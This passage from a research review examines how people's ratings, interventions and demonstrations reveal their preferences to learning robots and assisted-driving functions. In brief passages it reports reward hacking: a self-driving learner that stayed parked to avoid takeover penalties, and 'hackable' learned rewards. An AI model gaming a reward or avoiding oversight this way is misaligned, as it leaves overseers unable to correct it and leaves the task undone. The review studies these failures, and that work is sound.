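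How often people notice that their answers were changed depends heavily on the task and on when researchers ask. In *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur*, participants detected 40.5% of the changes made to their ratings of how sympathetic a face looked. Adolescents in *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* spotted about 10% of changes at once but reported more than half in retrospect. *Warnings to Counter Choice Blindness for Identification Decisions* found a similar difference when researchers switched eyewitnesses' choices. The eyewitnesses caught 18.9% of the switches at once and 60.9% at some point.

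These later reports raise the possibility that people notice the swaps without saying so. Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, tested this with 41 people who chose between photographs on a computer, with no card trick. Participants objected to 56.4% of the swaps at the time. When the researchers later explained the deception and asked which pairs had been switched, participants identified about 84% of them and rarely picked a pair that had not been switched. Their pupils, which widen with surprise, widened more on swaps they did not mention than on ordinary trials.

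A wider pupil shows that the swap registered in some way, but not that the person consciously recognized it. People may also have worked out some of the swaps only when they looked at the pairs again. Their own explanations are stronger evidence. Of the ten participants who never objected, nine said they had thought the wrong pictures were part of the experiment, and eight said they had gone along and made up reasons for the picture in front of them. Grassi and colleagues therefore attribute much of choice blindness to people's reluctance to speak up rather than to ignorance of their own choices.

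Either explanation is a problem for researchers who ask people to confirm what a machine has learned about them. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tried the swap on a task that companies use to train reward models for chatbots. Fifty paid participants each compared 20 pairs of written AI responses and picked the better one. For four of the pairs, the next page showed the response they had rejected, labeled as their choice, and asked them to explain why they had picked it. Participants explicitly objected to only 9% of the 200 swaps, according to two language models that classified their explanations. They could no longer see the two responses side by side, so anyone with a vague suspicion could not check it.

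Wu treats the result as evidence that the preferences used to train reward models are unstable. But the swaps took place after people had chosen, so their original choices may have been sound. The experiment shows that people often fail to correct a false record of their preferences, either because they don't notice the error or because they notice it and say nothing.

Robots that summarize what they have learned rely on this kind of correction. Shankar and colleagues' participants, for example, largely agreed with the rules drawn from their comments. Results from text and photographs may not apply to robot behavior, and people may examine rules about their own care more closely than a stranger's face. Researchers could check whether people notice wrong rules by mixing in a few drawn from somebody else's comments, after warning participants that some rules might be wrong so that nobody stays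 silent out of politeness. If people rejected the other person's rules and kept their own, their agreement would be good evidence that the learner had inferred their preferences correctly.

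## Do people who approve of the behavior stop correcting it?

Researchers have to ask for a rating, but a driver who dislikes what an assisted car is doing can press a pedal at any moment. Researchers often measure approval by the intervention rate, which is how often, or for how much of the time, a person overrides the machine. If people who approve of a machine's behavior do stop correcting it, engineers could monitor approval on ordinary roads for years without a questionnaire.

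### A car that learned where its driver wanted more speed

Schwager, Anastasio and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, recorded ratings and interventions from 43 drivers. They started from a speed-control function that combines cruise control with a map. It never exceeds the speed limit, so it slows in time for a lower limit and speeds up only after passing the sign for a higher one. It also brakes for bends. The driver steers, and can override the speed with either pedal or use a lever to set it slightly above or below the limit. The ordinary version does not store these changes, so the driver has to repeat them on every trip.

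The adaptive version rewrites its planned speeds after each trip. Because people react late, it first stretches each pedal intervention backward along the road:

d′ = d − α·(d_end − d)

Here d is a position within the intervention, d_end is where the intervention ended, and α is 0.5. If a driver held the accelerator from the 200 m mark to the 260 m mark, the start moves back to 170 m and the end stays at 260 m. The start can move back by at most the distance driven in three seconds, and by less near sharp bends. The algorithm then adjusts the stretched speeds so they join the rest of the trip without a jump. Because people also overreact, it averages the adjusted speeds with the speeds it had planned and smooths the result. If the plan was 70 km/h and the driver went at 80, the new plan is 75. If the driver accelerates to 80 again on the next trip, the plan becomes 77.5. The function copies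 lever changes without averaging them.

This algorithm stores speeds for places on one road and does not infer a reward. Because it doesn't estimate why the driver wanted those speeds, it could not generalize to a new road, unlike a robot that updates reward weights after a push. The preferences were the participants' own, since the researchers told them to drive as they would in real life.

Each person drove a 4.5 km country road in a moving simulator. After two practice drives, they made three drives with the ordinary function and then three with the adaptive one. They could intervene on the first two drives of each set but not on the third, and they filled in the questionnaires after the third. The adaptive function started with what it had learned from the second drive with the ordinary function.

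| Average | Ordinary function | Adaptive function |
|---|---|---|
| General satisfaction, out of 5 | 3.69 | 4.27 |
| Satisfaction with the speeds, out of 5 | 3.06 | 4.14 |
| Time under any intervention | 54.68% | 22.97% |
| Time on a pedal | 22.32% | 12.04% |
| Time under a lever setting | 39.76% | 12.42% |

All five differences were statistically significant. Across the group, approval rose and corrections fell. Schwager and colleagues do not report whether the drivers whose ratings rose most also reduced their interventions most, so the study doesn't show that the two changes are correlated across individual drivers.

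Everyone tried the adaptive function second because it first had to learn from interventions, so practice may have contributed to the results. The researchers recruited the participants internally, from regular users of driver assistance, and the session took one hour. Nobody rode with speeds learned from another driver, so a single faster speed plan for everyone might have pleased them nearly as much.

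### Liking the speeds but not the system

Forty of the 43 drivers were more satisfied with the adaptive function's speeds, but only 34 gave it a higher general rating than the ordinary function. Three rated the two equally, and six rated the adaptive function lower. Since only three drivers preferred the ordinary function's speeds, at least three of those six must have preferred the adaptive function's speeds.

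Several drivers said the adaptive function did not show what it was doing. The display could show 70 km/h as both the speed limit and the set speed while the car drove faster or slower because of something the driver had done on an earlier trip. Participants would have liked an icon or a short message. The researchers had told them only that the functions adapted to their preferences in some way, so a manufacturer could probably avoid some of this confusion by explaining how the learning works.

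People can approve of a machine's behavior without trusting the machine, and they may intervene because they lack either approval or trust. A driver who doesn't know why the car is speeding up may brake, even if she would have chosen that speed herself. A system learning from her braking would then wrongly infer that she wanted to go slower.

### What the intervention rate counts

Part of the drop in intervention time comes from how the researchers measured it. With the ordinary function, a lever change counted as an intervention for as long as the setting was active, so a single movement could count for half a minute. The adaptive function carried settings over from the previous trip, and the researchers counted only new ones. A car that stored lever settings and learned nothing from the pedals would also have shown a large drop. Pedal time is a better comparison, because holding a pedal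 takes continuous effort with either function. Pedal time fell by 46%, while total intervention time fell by 58%.

The frequency and duration of corrections can also give opposite results, as they did in *Real-time Learning of Driving Gap Preference for Personalized Adaptive Cruise Control* (Zhao, Liao and colleagues, 2023). Five people followed another car in a simulator, driving as they preferred, and IRL inferred a reward from each person's driving. The automated car then kept whatever gap scored highest under that reward at each speed. Unlike the passengers in the replay and imitation studies, these drivers experienced behavior optimized under a reward inferred from their own demonstrations. But they responded to it only by using the pedals, and Zhao and colleagues report no ratings from the experiment.

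| How the car chose its gap | Time on a pedal | Interventions per minute |
|---|---|---|
| Preset chosen by the driver | 20.3% | 10.7 |
| Preset, adjusted after corrections | 8.2% | 6.3 |
| IRL | 14.5% | 6.4 |
| IRL, adjusted after corrections | 7.5% | 4.1 |

Zhao and colleagues infer from the lower rates that the drivers were more satisfied. IRL did do better than the preset gap on average, but the only presets were 1, 3 and 4 seconds, so someone who wanted 2 seconds had no good choice. One driver intervened less often with IRL than with the preset, about five times a minute instead of six or seven, but spent more time on the pedals, about 17% instead of 14%. These measures leave it unclear which car the driver preferred, which a rating might have settled.

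The corrections also appear to have helped more than the demonstrations. Adjusting a preset gap during the drive reduced pedal time almost as much as combining those adjustments with IRL. With only five drivers, the small difference is weak evidence that adding IRL helped.

### Do dissatisfied drivers intervene more?

An earlier field study, *An Analysis of Driver-Initiated Takeovers during Assisted Driving* (Schwager, Grimm and colleagues, 2024), offers more direct evidence of a link between interventions and ratings. It analyzes data from 17 Porsche employees who each commuted for a week in a car with the ordinary, non-learning function. After every intervention, the driver dictated the reason into a phone. The researchers recorded 3,335 interventions in 92.8 hours, or one every 1.7 minutes.

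Drivers who intervened more often per minute were less satisfied (correlation −0.602), though with 17 people the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.2 to −0.8. Dissatisfied drivers may correct the car more, or drivers may become dissatisfied because correcting it is a chore, especially when each correction also requires a voice note. All 17 agreed that they would be more satisfied if they had to intervene less. *Exploring user acceptance of autonomous vehicles*, by a different group, also reports that acceptance drops markedly when people take over.

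Many of the interventions had nothing to do with driving style. With each driver weighted equally, 53.7% of interventions expressed a personal preference, such as driving slightly above the limit. Another 27.7% dealt with traffic that the function was not designed to handle, such as a red light, and 12.3% corrected faulty map or sensor data. The number of interventions per minute correlated significantly with satisfaction for situations the function was supposed to handle (−0.528), but not for other situations (−0.315). Schwager and colleagues suggest that drivers may be more forgiving when a system was not designed for the situation. That is plausible, but with 17 people, the difference between the two correlations could easily arise by chance.

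Zheng, Akash and colleagues (2022), in *Identification of Adaptive Driving Style Preference through Implicit Inputs*, had 36 people ride through simulated city traffic in a car that could switch between four driving styles, from highly defensive to highly aggressive. The researchers asked them to press a pedal whenever they felt unsafe or uncomfortable. The simulation also paused so that riders could say whether they wanted the car to drive more aggressively, more defensively or the same. In 660 of the 932 usable answers, riders wanted no change. They wanted more defensive driving in 202 and more aggressive driving in 70.

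The researchers then tried to predict these answers from takeovers, the current driving style, pedal use, gaze, pupil size, grip and heart rate. Their model was right about 77% of the time for people it had not been trained on, compared with 71% for always guessing "no change". Takeovers and the other measurements gave some information about who wanted a change, but they were a poor substitute for asking.

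In *Investigating Users' Preferences in Adaptive Driving Styles for Level 2 Driving Automation*, Sajedinia, Akash and colleagues (2022) report on what appears to be the same experiment. They found that trust was important in both the driving style people preferred and their decisions to take over. Preferences were also related to the traffic situation, braking and how aggressively the car drove. Takeovers, like the survey answers about driving style, may therefore partly reflect distrust of the car.

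### Why is silence weak evidence of approval?

In the Porsche field study, 13 of the 17 drivers agreed that they were satisfied with the car outside the situations where they had intervened. Three were neutral and one disagreed. Not correcting the car therefore went with approval for most of these drivers, but not for about a quarter of them.

One reason is that intervening takes effort. *MILE* (2025), which models when people step in to correct a robot, assumes that a person intervenes only if their own action would be considerably better than what they expect the robot to do. A simple version of this rule is that a person intervenes when

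R(own action) − R(expected behavior) > c

where c is the cost of intervening, measured in units of reward. The invented passenger from earlier prefers a gap of 1.5 s, and a gap of 1.0 s costs her 0.25 in reward. If intervening costs 0.3, she will leave the car alone.

She will leave the car alone at any gap between about 0.96 s and 2.34 s, because she loses less than 0.3 throughout that range. If she doesn't correct it, we can rule out very short and very long gaps, but we learn almost nothing about which gap in between she prefers. If the manufacturer added a button that reduced the effort of correcting to 0.2, she would start correcting the 1.0 s gap, although her opinion of it had not changed. A lower intervention rate may therefore mean only that one car is harder to correct than another.

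The effort of a correction can also depend on its direction. In the Porsche function, the automation resumes after the driver presses and releases the accelerator, but braking switches it off until the driver turns it back on. Slowing the car with a pedal therefore takes more work than speeding it up. In the field study, 85% of the preference-based speed changes on straight roads were increases. This is probably mainly because the car never exceeded the speed limit, but the extra work of braking would also skew the record toward increases.

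Learning can also end too early if people correct only errors large enough to be worth the effort, as in the earlier example of a cup pressed only partway down to the preferred height. Suppose a driver wants to go 80 km/h but won't bother with the pedal when the car is within 3 km/h of that. The adaptive function would raise its planned speed from 70 to 75 and then to 77.5, where it would stay because the driver would no longer correct it.

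The rule also depends on what the person expects. *MILE* gives the example of a robot moving quickly toward a glass jar at the edge of a countertop. Someone who expects a collision may grab the controls even if the robot was about to stop, while someone who trusts the robot may do nothing until the jar breaks.

Engineers who train a machine only to avoid interventions can get behavior that nobody wants. In one test of *HAIM-DRL* (2024), a system for training self-driving cars with a human supervisor, the researchers applied the same penalty for every takeover, and the car learned to stay parked at its starting point. They suspect that badly timed takeovers contributed. Making the penalty smaller when the car's action resembled the human's reduced the problem. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026) illustrates the general problem with a simulated craft that can avoid interventions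 either by landing safely or by never going near the ground. Its proposed method also uses the machine's behavior before training to help choose among the many ways to avoid interventions.

### When a correction is misleading

Corrections are more informative than silence, but some are accidental. Drivers in the field study labeled 77 of their interventions as unintentional, or between four and five per driver in a week. The adaptive function in the simulator learned from every intervention, including accidental ones, and the affected drivers found it irritating and difficult to undo what it had learned.

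Many corrections are also late or exaggerated, which is why the adaptive function shifts and averages them. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) found that braking rises sharply around the moment a driver takes over, peaks shortly afterwards and then falls, while accelerator use gradually increases. The lowest speed in such a recording may be part of the recovery rather than a speed the driver wants to keep. Zhao and colleagues had expected drivers to release the pedal once they reached the gap they wanted, but some released it early, some held it too long and some needed several attempts.

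People can also be wrong about what would help. In *Q-OIL* (2026), eight people familiar with remote control of robots supervised a simulated robot and tended to step in when it stopped making progress. The researchers used a fully trained robot's behavior to judge how well the human's action and the robot's should each lead to success. The human's action was better in only 51.8% to 69.9% of corrections.

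A correction may also apply to only one place. In *Adjustment of an Assisted Driving Function Based on Driver-Initiated Takeovers* (Schwager, Svaral and colleagues, 2024), drivers intervened consistently at 24.9% of the distinct locations in a set of real-world trips. Someone might speed up in a few curves on the way to work and leave the car alone in others that look much the same on a map. A function that stores speeds by location can handle these corrections even if the reason for them is unknown. A reward learner would need a feature that distinguishes those curves, such as how far ahead the driver can see. Otherwise it would apply the correction to curves where the driver was content.

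The driver may instead have been reacting to traffic. Schwager (2026), in *Optimization and Personalization of Assisted Driving Functions based on Implicit Driver Feedback*, used the annotated trips to train a program to separate preferences from other reasons for intervening. The data described the car ahead but no other traffic. When drivers braked before a turn because they wanted to take it more slowly, the program misclassified 34% of the cases as reactions to traffic.

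These errors were much more common for braking than for accelerating. The program recognized over 90% of the cases in each category of preference-based accelerator use, but only 50% to 75% in each category of preference-based braking. A car that learned only from interventions it classified as preferences would miss many more of the cases where the driver wanted to go slower than where the driver wanted to go faster. It could end up going faster than its driver wants, and the driver would have to keep braking.

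Repeated trips would help distinguish preferences from accidental presses, because only a preference is likely to produce a press in the same place every morning. But no study appears to have followed the same drivers for weeks with a car that kept learning from them. The field study lasted a week for each driver, and its car did not learn. In the simulator, drivers still overrode the adaptive function nearly a quarter of the time, and Schwager and colleagues leave open whether that share would ever reach zero. Even if it fell over several months, researchers would need to ask for ratings along the way to tell whether drivers had come to like the speeds or had given up correcting them.

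## Why do demonstrations and endorsements come apart?

People may object to behavior learned from their own demonstrations for two kinds of reasons. The demonstration can differ from what the person wants because of limited skill, a change of role or the effort of demonstrating. The robot's behavior can also differ from the demonstration because the learner lacks a feature, misjudges human error or optimizes too far. For example, a driver who brakes because her car is going too fast may be objecting to how she drove when she taught it, or to what the learner inferred from her driving. The remedy depends on the cause. Better controls won't help if she drives exactly as she means to but wants to be driven differently. If her hand slipped during the demonstration, giving the learner more features won't fix the problem.

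### Limited skill with the controls

People often know what they want a machine to do but can't do it themselves. In *InterPReT* (2026), laypeople taught a simulated race car by imitation, with no inferred reward. Some could not reliably finish the track, so they demonstrated it in separate segments, which was possible only because the study let them choose where the car started. If they had had to drive whole laps, the learner would have received failed laps.

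Slips tend to vary between attempts. An arm may pass too close to an obstacle on one attempt and too far from it on the next, and practice reduces this variation. People can also recognize a slip and redo it, as de Heuvel and colleagues' participants could when they drew paths on a virtual floor. If limited skill explains why people don't endorse what they demonstrate, they should dislike replays of their own demonstrations, and the gap between those replays and what they want should shrink with practice or easier controls.

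*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) describes a method that can work without skilled demonstrations. It learns from labeled examples how behavior relates to reward, so a demonstration only has to reveal the goal, not achieve it. In simulated pick-and-place tasks, the demonstrations were gestures that reached toward the goal but never picked up anything. Robots trained on the inferred rewards scored 0.82 on a normalized measure of closeness to the goal, compared with 0.90 for robots trained on the true rewards and zero or less for every imitation method. However, someone has to label the examples, and complicated rewards still require many labels.

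### From driver to passenger

In *The effect of perceived control on risk taking*, Horswill and McKenna (1999) used video simulations to measure the risks that 96 drivers preferred to take. They told half to imagine they were driving and half to imagine they were passengers. Those who imagined driving chose significantly faster speeds. Clumsiness and physical effort can't explain the difference, because neither group was really driving. Horswill and McKenna suggest that people who feel in control are comfortable with more risk, even if the control is an illusion.

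The two groups did not differ significantly in following distance, overtaking or the gaps in traffic they would accept. This fits poorly with the example of the invented passenger, who wants a longer following gap than she keeps as a driver. But with 48 people in each group, the experiment had an 80% chance or better of detecting only differences of about 0.57 standard deviations or more, so it could easily have missed smaller ones. The experiment is evidence that role affects speed, but it doesn't settle whether role affects the other habits. Basu and colleagues cite it as a parallel to their finding that people preferred to be driven more defensively than they drove.

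However, Martinez, Bonnefon and Hoskens (2009), in *Active Involvement, not Illusory Control, increases Risk Taking in a Gambling Game*, attribute the extra risk to active involvement rather than a feeling of control. If they are right, someone supervising an automated car, who can stop it at any moment but otherwise has little to do, should want to go slower than when she drives, like any other passenger. If perceived control matters instead, she should accept speeds close to her own.

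An effect of role should persist as people practice, unlike an effect of skill. It also shouldn't depend on whose driving the passenger is judging. A passenger who finds her own 1.0 s gap too short should object just as much to a stranger's, and should return to 1.0 s when she drives again.

People can also dislike a replay of their own demonstration because they were teaching when they gave it. In two experiments, Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016), in *Showing versus Doing*, found that people act differently when they are teaching a task than when they are just doing it. Even standard IRL algorithms learned better from the teaching demonstrations. Someone who wants a robot to avoid a laptop might swing its arm around the laptop in an exaggerated arc. She may find the arc silly when she sees a replay, even though it was good evidence of what she wanted.

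### Effort that people spend only when they act

Effort pulls a demonstration toward whatever is easiest. Suppose a person guiding an arm past a laptop wants it to stay 30 cm away. Let the cost to her of passing at a distance of d centimeters be (30 − d)²/20, and let each centimeter of detour cost her e in effort. She will choose the distance that minimizes

(30 − d)²/20 + e·d

which is d = 30 − 10e. If e is 1, she will demonstrate 20 cm. When the robot does the work, the effort costs her nothing, so she wants 30 cm. A learner that ignores effort will conclude that 20 cm was her ideal.

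Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, model the effort of giving a correction but not the effort of giving a demonstration. Their correction model penalizes the force of the push, which builds in the assumption that people push no harder than they need to. Their demonstration model has no such penalty, because they assume that someone guiding a robot's arm through a whole task cares mainly about where it goes. Adding a penalty would also require an estimate of how much each person minds the effort.

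No study appears to have tested whether effort distorts demonstrations for robots. People in *Asking Smarter Questions* found guiding an arm by hand far more physically demanding than choosing between trajectories, but their average scores for the rest of the workload were close, at 22.7 and 20.1. The extra effort of guiding therefore seems mainly physical. That gives people a reason to cut a detour short, but it doesn't show that they did.

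Researchers could test this by adding resistance to the arm for some of the demonstrations. If people then guide the arm closer to the laptop but still pick 30 cm when they watch the robot pass at several distances, effort is the cause, because a change of role would not make demonstrations depend on how heavy the arm feels. Added resistance could also make people clumsier, but that should scatter the paths in both directions rather than shift them toward the laptop, as effort should.

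### Features missing from the learner's model

A learner's hypothesis space is the set of reward functions it can represent. If none of them captures what the person wants, the space is misspecified. Misspecification is normal. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a review, acknowledges that features inevitably miss things the expert cared about.

Bobu and colleagues had 12 people guide an arm carrying a cup of coffee from a shelf to a table, past a laptop. The robot could score a path on its efficiency, its closeness to the table and its closeness to the laptop. Instead of fixing β, the researchers had the robot infer it along with the weights. If β is low for every set of weights, nothing in the hypothesis space explains the demonstration well. (They kept the overall length of the weight vector at 1 so that values of β could be compared.)

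When the researchers asked people to avoid the laptop, the robot inferred the right weights with a high β from 10 of the 12 demonstrations. They then asked people to keep the cup away from their own bodies, but the robot had no feature for this. Its belief spread almost evenly over all the weights, with β near its minimum. A robot in that state could stop and ask what the person meant.

This warning sometimes failed when people started from a different position. Some of the paths that avoided the person's body also avoided the laptop, and the robot inferred from one of these, with high confidence, that the person wanted to protect the laptop. People might well approve of this robot, since it would keep hot coffee away from them as long as the laptop stayed where it was. If someone moved the laptop to the far side of the table, the robot might take the cup closer to the person to avoid it.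 If people stop approving when two features no longer occur together, this suggests that one of the features is missing from the model. Adding it and rerunning the inference on the old demonstrations should restore approval.

In a second experiment, 12 people pushed a robot arm to correct it as it carried a cup. One version of the robot learned from every push. The other estimated how well its features explained each push and learned less when they explained it poorly. When people were correcting something for which the robot had no feature, the second version ended with significantly lower regret (p = .001). It avoided learning something false, but without the feature it could not learn what the person wanted. In the survey, the questions about unintended learning showed a significant effect (p = .0046), but the questions about whether the robot had done the task as the participant wanted,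 and whether it had understood how they wanted it done, did not. A survey with only the latter questions could have missed the effect.

### Mistakes that the learner reads as preferences

Even with the right features, a learner that treats all errors as random can infer the wrong preferences from a person's mistakes. For example, if someone neglects a laptop by mistake, the learner can infer that they don't care about it.

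*Robots That Know What to Ask* shows that collecting more demonstrations may not help. The study started with a fixed set of demonstrations that neglected one feature. Twelve people who knew all the objectives then gave more demonstrations, and the researchers measured how much the quality of the learned reward changed, as a share of the range between the worst and best trajectories.

| Before the new demonstrations, the robot | Change in reward quality |
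|---|---|
| Gave no guidance | −1.8% |
| Showed what it had learned so far | −1.6% |
| Named the neglected feature | +2.1% |

These changes are small, and part of the benefit of naming the feature came from the learner giving more weight to the new demonstrations on that feature. But watching the robot go wrong did not help people teach it better, so someone can reject what a robot does and still be unable to show it what was missing.

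Simulations in *Asking Smarter Questions* show that such demonstrations can mislead a learner. One learner discarded everything the demonstrations implied about the neglected features, treated irrelevant features as unimportant, and then asked which of two trajectories the simulated person preferred. After five questions, it did 13.0% better on average than a standard learner that kept all the evidence from the demonstrations. Another version also treated irrelevant features as unimportant but kept the misleading evidence, and it gained less, so discarding the evidence about the neglected features was better than using it.

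People also improve as they demonstrate. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) notes that earlier models of human feedback assume a person's way of acting stays fixed, and it relaxes that assumption. A reward-learning method that assumes constant reliability gives someone's clumsy first attempt as much weight as their tenth.

Asking the person to focus on a feature can distinguish neglect from indifference. Someone who had neglected the laptop will start keeping a steady distance from it, while someone who doesn't care about it has no reason to. If the feature is missing from the learner's model, the person's new paths may be steadier, but the learner still can't represent what those paths have in common.

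### What optimization does to a small error

A planner can turn an error in the weights into behavior that nobody demonstrated. Let w be the person's true weights and ŵ the learned ones. Let ξ* be the trajectory that is best for the person and ξ̂ the one the planner chooses. Because the planner chose ξ̂, it must score at least as high as ξ* under the learned weights. It follows that

w·(Φ(ξ*) − Φ(ξ̂)) ≤ (w − ŵ)·(Φ(ξ*) − Φ(ξ̂))

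The left side is the reward the person loses. The right side multiplies the error in each feature's weight by the difference in that feature between the two trajectories. Suppose one weight is off by 0.1. If that feature can differ by at most 2 between trajectories in the teaching scene, the person loses at most 0.2. In a new scene where it can differ by 20, she could lose 2 from the same error. The formula also covers features missing from the learner's model, because the learner in effect gives them a weight of zero, so the error is as large as the true weight.

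In Palan and colleagues' experiment, a planner carried an error into a new scene, the arm did not reach for its target, and people rejected the behavior. This is the clearest case of people rejecting behavior after such an error. Demonstrating the task in varied scenes makes these errors less likely. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* cites a 2022 proof that a learned reward transfers to new environments if the demonstrations come from environments whose dynamics differ enough, even when the reward is not fully known.

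A planner can also go wrong in the scene where the person taught. Bobu and colleagues' robot measured closeness to the table by adding up the cup's distance from the table at every point on the path. From all 12 demonstrations together, the robot correctly inferred that people cared about closeness to the table. But a planner that maximized this feature alone would have dropped the cup at once to just above the table and kept it there, while most participants lowered it gradually. The researchers did not ask these participants to judge such a motion.

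More flexible rewards have a similar weakness. *Supervised Reward Inference* sometimes produced "hackable" rewards, which a robot can score well on without doing the task. This happened when the training data left out situations the robot might explore.

Researchers can check the planner by scoring both the person's replay and the robot's behavior with the learned reward. If the robot's behavior scores lower than the replay, the planner has failed to find a good path, and the weights may be fine. If the robot's behavior scores higher but the person prefers the replay, the reward is wrong about at least one of the two. In that case, keeping the planner close to the demonstrations should restore approval, if the person liked the demonstrations.

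### A test that separates the causes

A single rating of a robot cannot tell these explanations apart, but a comparison can narrow them down. Each person would watch a replay of their own demonstration, the behavior optimized under their inferred reward, and a range of alternatives, all in the same scene and in random order. The difference between the favorite alternative and the optimized behavior then splits into two parts:

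favorite − optimized = (favorite − replay) + (replay − optimized)

The first bracket is the demonstration gap, or how far the person's own performance falls short of what they want. The second is the learning gap, or how much the robot lost through inference and optimization. The ratings below are invented and use a scale from 1 to 7.

| Invented participant | Replay | Optimized | Favorite alternative | Demonstration gap | Learning gap |
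|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 3 | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| B | 6 | 2 | 6 | 0 | 4 |
| C | 3 | 5 | 6 | 3 | −2 |
| D | 4 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 2 |

Participant A could be the driver who wants a longer gap as a passenger. The robot copied her accurately, but she dislikes both its behavior and her own. B likes his own performance but not the robot's, so the fault lies in the features, the assumptions about error or the optimizer. C's robot did better than C, probably because the learner smoothed out some mistakes. D has both A's problem and B's, and fixing only one would leave the robot's behavior two points below D's favorite.

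Researchers could look for B's problem without a new demonstration. They could add a feature, change the assumptions about error or restrict the planner, and show him each result. A would have to demonstrate again, after more practice or with lighter controls. If she still drove the same way and still disliked the ride, the likely explanation would be the change from driver to passenger.

The favorite's rating can exaggerate the demonstration gap because it is the highest of several ratings. Suppose a person likes the replay and five alternatives equally, but each rating varies randomly with a standard deviation of one point. The highest-rated alternative will on average score about 1.2 points above the replay, creating an apparent demonstration gap where none exists. Researchers can avoid this by having people pick a favorite and then rate it again alongside the replay. The ratings should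 also be close together in time, because preferences can change as people get used to a robot.

People can also give two behaviors the same rating but see different faults in them. Participant A might dislike the replay for following too closely and the optimized car for braking too hard, so researchers should compare the behavior as well as the scores. To test a new scene, they also need the person to demonstrate in that scene, and they would leave that recording out of the data used to infer the reward so that they can use it as the replay.

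None of the studies described so far includes all three conditions. Basu and colleagues tested a replay and three alternatives, and Käthner and Griesche tested a replay and four typical styles. Both studies could measure a demonstration gap, but neither optimized an inferred reward. Palan and colleagues tested optimized behavior without a replay. Their demonstrations were clumsy and their reward was faulty, so both gaps may have been present, but we can't tell from the ratings how much each contributed. Zhao and colleagues' drivers experienced preset following gaps and an optimized one, but no replay, and they gave no ratings.

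Palan and colleagues designed a teaching method, Iterated Correction, that comes close to this test. In each question, the person ranks their own demonstration against two generated trajectories, and the top-ranked trajectory is used in place of the demonstration in the next question. In a driving simulation that started from a poor demonstration, Iterated Correction learned as much in 10 questions as the ordinary method did in well over 25. The ordinary method needed about 20 when it started from a good demonstration. The researchers tested Iterated Correction only in simulation, not in their user study. With real people, the first ranking would show whether they preferred something else to their own demonstration. To measure the learning gap as well, researchers would have to add the behavior optimized under the current reward as a fourth option, because the method generates trajectories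 for the information they provide.

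## How does getting used to a robot change the judgment?

If a person rates a robot's behavior 4 out of 7 in her first week and 5 in her third, the robot may have improved, or she may have gotten used to it. Three changes in her can raise the rating even if the robot's reward stays fixed. She may learn to predict what the robot will do, so it startles her less. She may change her own actions to suit it, for example by keeping to the side of the corridor it doesn't use. Or her preferences may change, so that she likes behavior she used to dislike.

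Ratings alone can't distinguish these changes, but corrections and new demonstrations should help. The table gives the pattern that each change should produce.

| What changes | Ratings | Corrections | New demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her predictions | Rise, mainly for comfort and predictability | Fewer made in alarm | Stay the same |
| Her actions | Rise as shared work goes more smoothly | Fewer, because she gives way first | Move toward the robot's way, then back once it is gone |
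| Her preferences | Rise even for behavior she only watches | Fewer, and she may object if the robot returns to its old behavior | Move toward the robot's way and stay there |

The last column is the least reliable because people can keep a habit the robot caused after the robot is gone, even if what they want hasn't changed.

### Learning what the robot will do

In *Familiarization to Robot Motion* (2014), Dragan and Srinivasa had people learn from a robot rather than teach it, because novices find it hard to give good demonstrations. The two-armed robot, HERB, reached for a bottle along paths optimized for a reward that favored short paths and distance from obstacles. Engineers wrote this reward, so the robot's motion was not based on anything learned from the participants.

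Twenty-five people recruited online watched videos of a robot arm making 13 reaches. Before and after, they imagined how the arm would move in six situations and picked the closest match from three filmed motions. They picked the robot's actual motion 62% of the time before the videos and 77% afterward. They did not improve in the two situations where the bottle was in a position the videos hadn't shown.

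The researchers then made the motion less natural by having the arm move more at the shoulder and less at the wrist. Among 24 new people, accuracy rose only from 34% to 48%. When the original motion was among the choices, people still picked it slightly more often than the motion they had just studied (48% to 43%). Showing 29 examples instead of 13 did not help, so a robot that moves oddly may keep surprising people.

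In a third experiment, 16 people stood as close to the physical robot as they dared, before and after watching the videos. Afterward they stood 7.35 inches closer on average (p = .0031), and half ended up closer than was safe. They agreed about as strongly as before that they would be comfortable working beside it (6.52 out of 7 before, 6.56 after), but these ratings had almost no room to rise. There was no control group that stood beside the robot twice without watching the videos, so some of the change in distance may come from having stood there before. Standing closer also doesn't mean that people liked the motion, since someone can predict where an arm will go and still wish it went another way.

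### Giving way to the robot

People who work with a robot may also start doing things its way. Nikolaidis and colleagues studied this in 2016 with 69 people and a table-carrying task, according to the review *Mapping Human-Agent Co-Learning and Co-Adaptation* (2025). *Planning with Verbal Communication for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2017) explains their model with the example of a person who wants to turn the table clockwise while the robot turns it counterclockwise. After each disagreement, the person may switch to the robot's direction. Their inclination to switch is called adaptability, α, and ranges from 0 (they never switch) to 1 (they almost surely do). *Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy* (2017) uses the same model, in which people respond only to their last few interactions with the robot.

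If a person has a 30% chance of switching to the robot's direction at each disagreement (α = 0.3) and the robot never gives way, the probability that they have switched after three disagreements is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. A demonstration recorded at that point would probably show the robot's direction. But α describes only behavior, and a person who switches may still prefer their original direction and be going along only to get the table through the door.

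*Mathematical Models of Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2017) compared three robots that shared control of a task with a person. One helped people reach the goal they preferred. Another ignored the person and always went to the goal that was best for the task. The third estimated how adaptable each person was and adjusted its behavior accordingly. People performed better with the third robot than with the one that followed their preference, because many of them adapted to it. They trusted these two robots about equally and had less trust in the one that ignored them.

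A trust rating can therefore stay about the same whether a robot pursues the person's original goal or leads them to another one. In these experiments, the robot already knew the task goal, which makes it easier to justify leading people toward it, but no such standard exists for how closely a robot should pass someone in a corridor.

### Ratings over repeated rides

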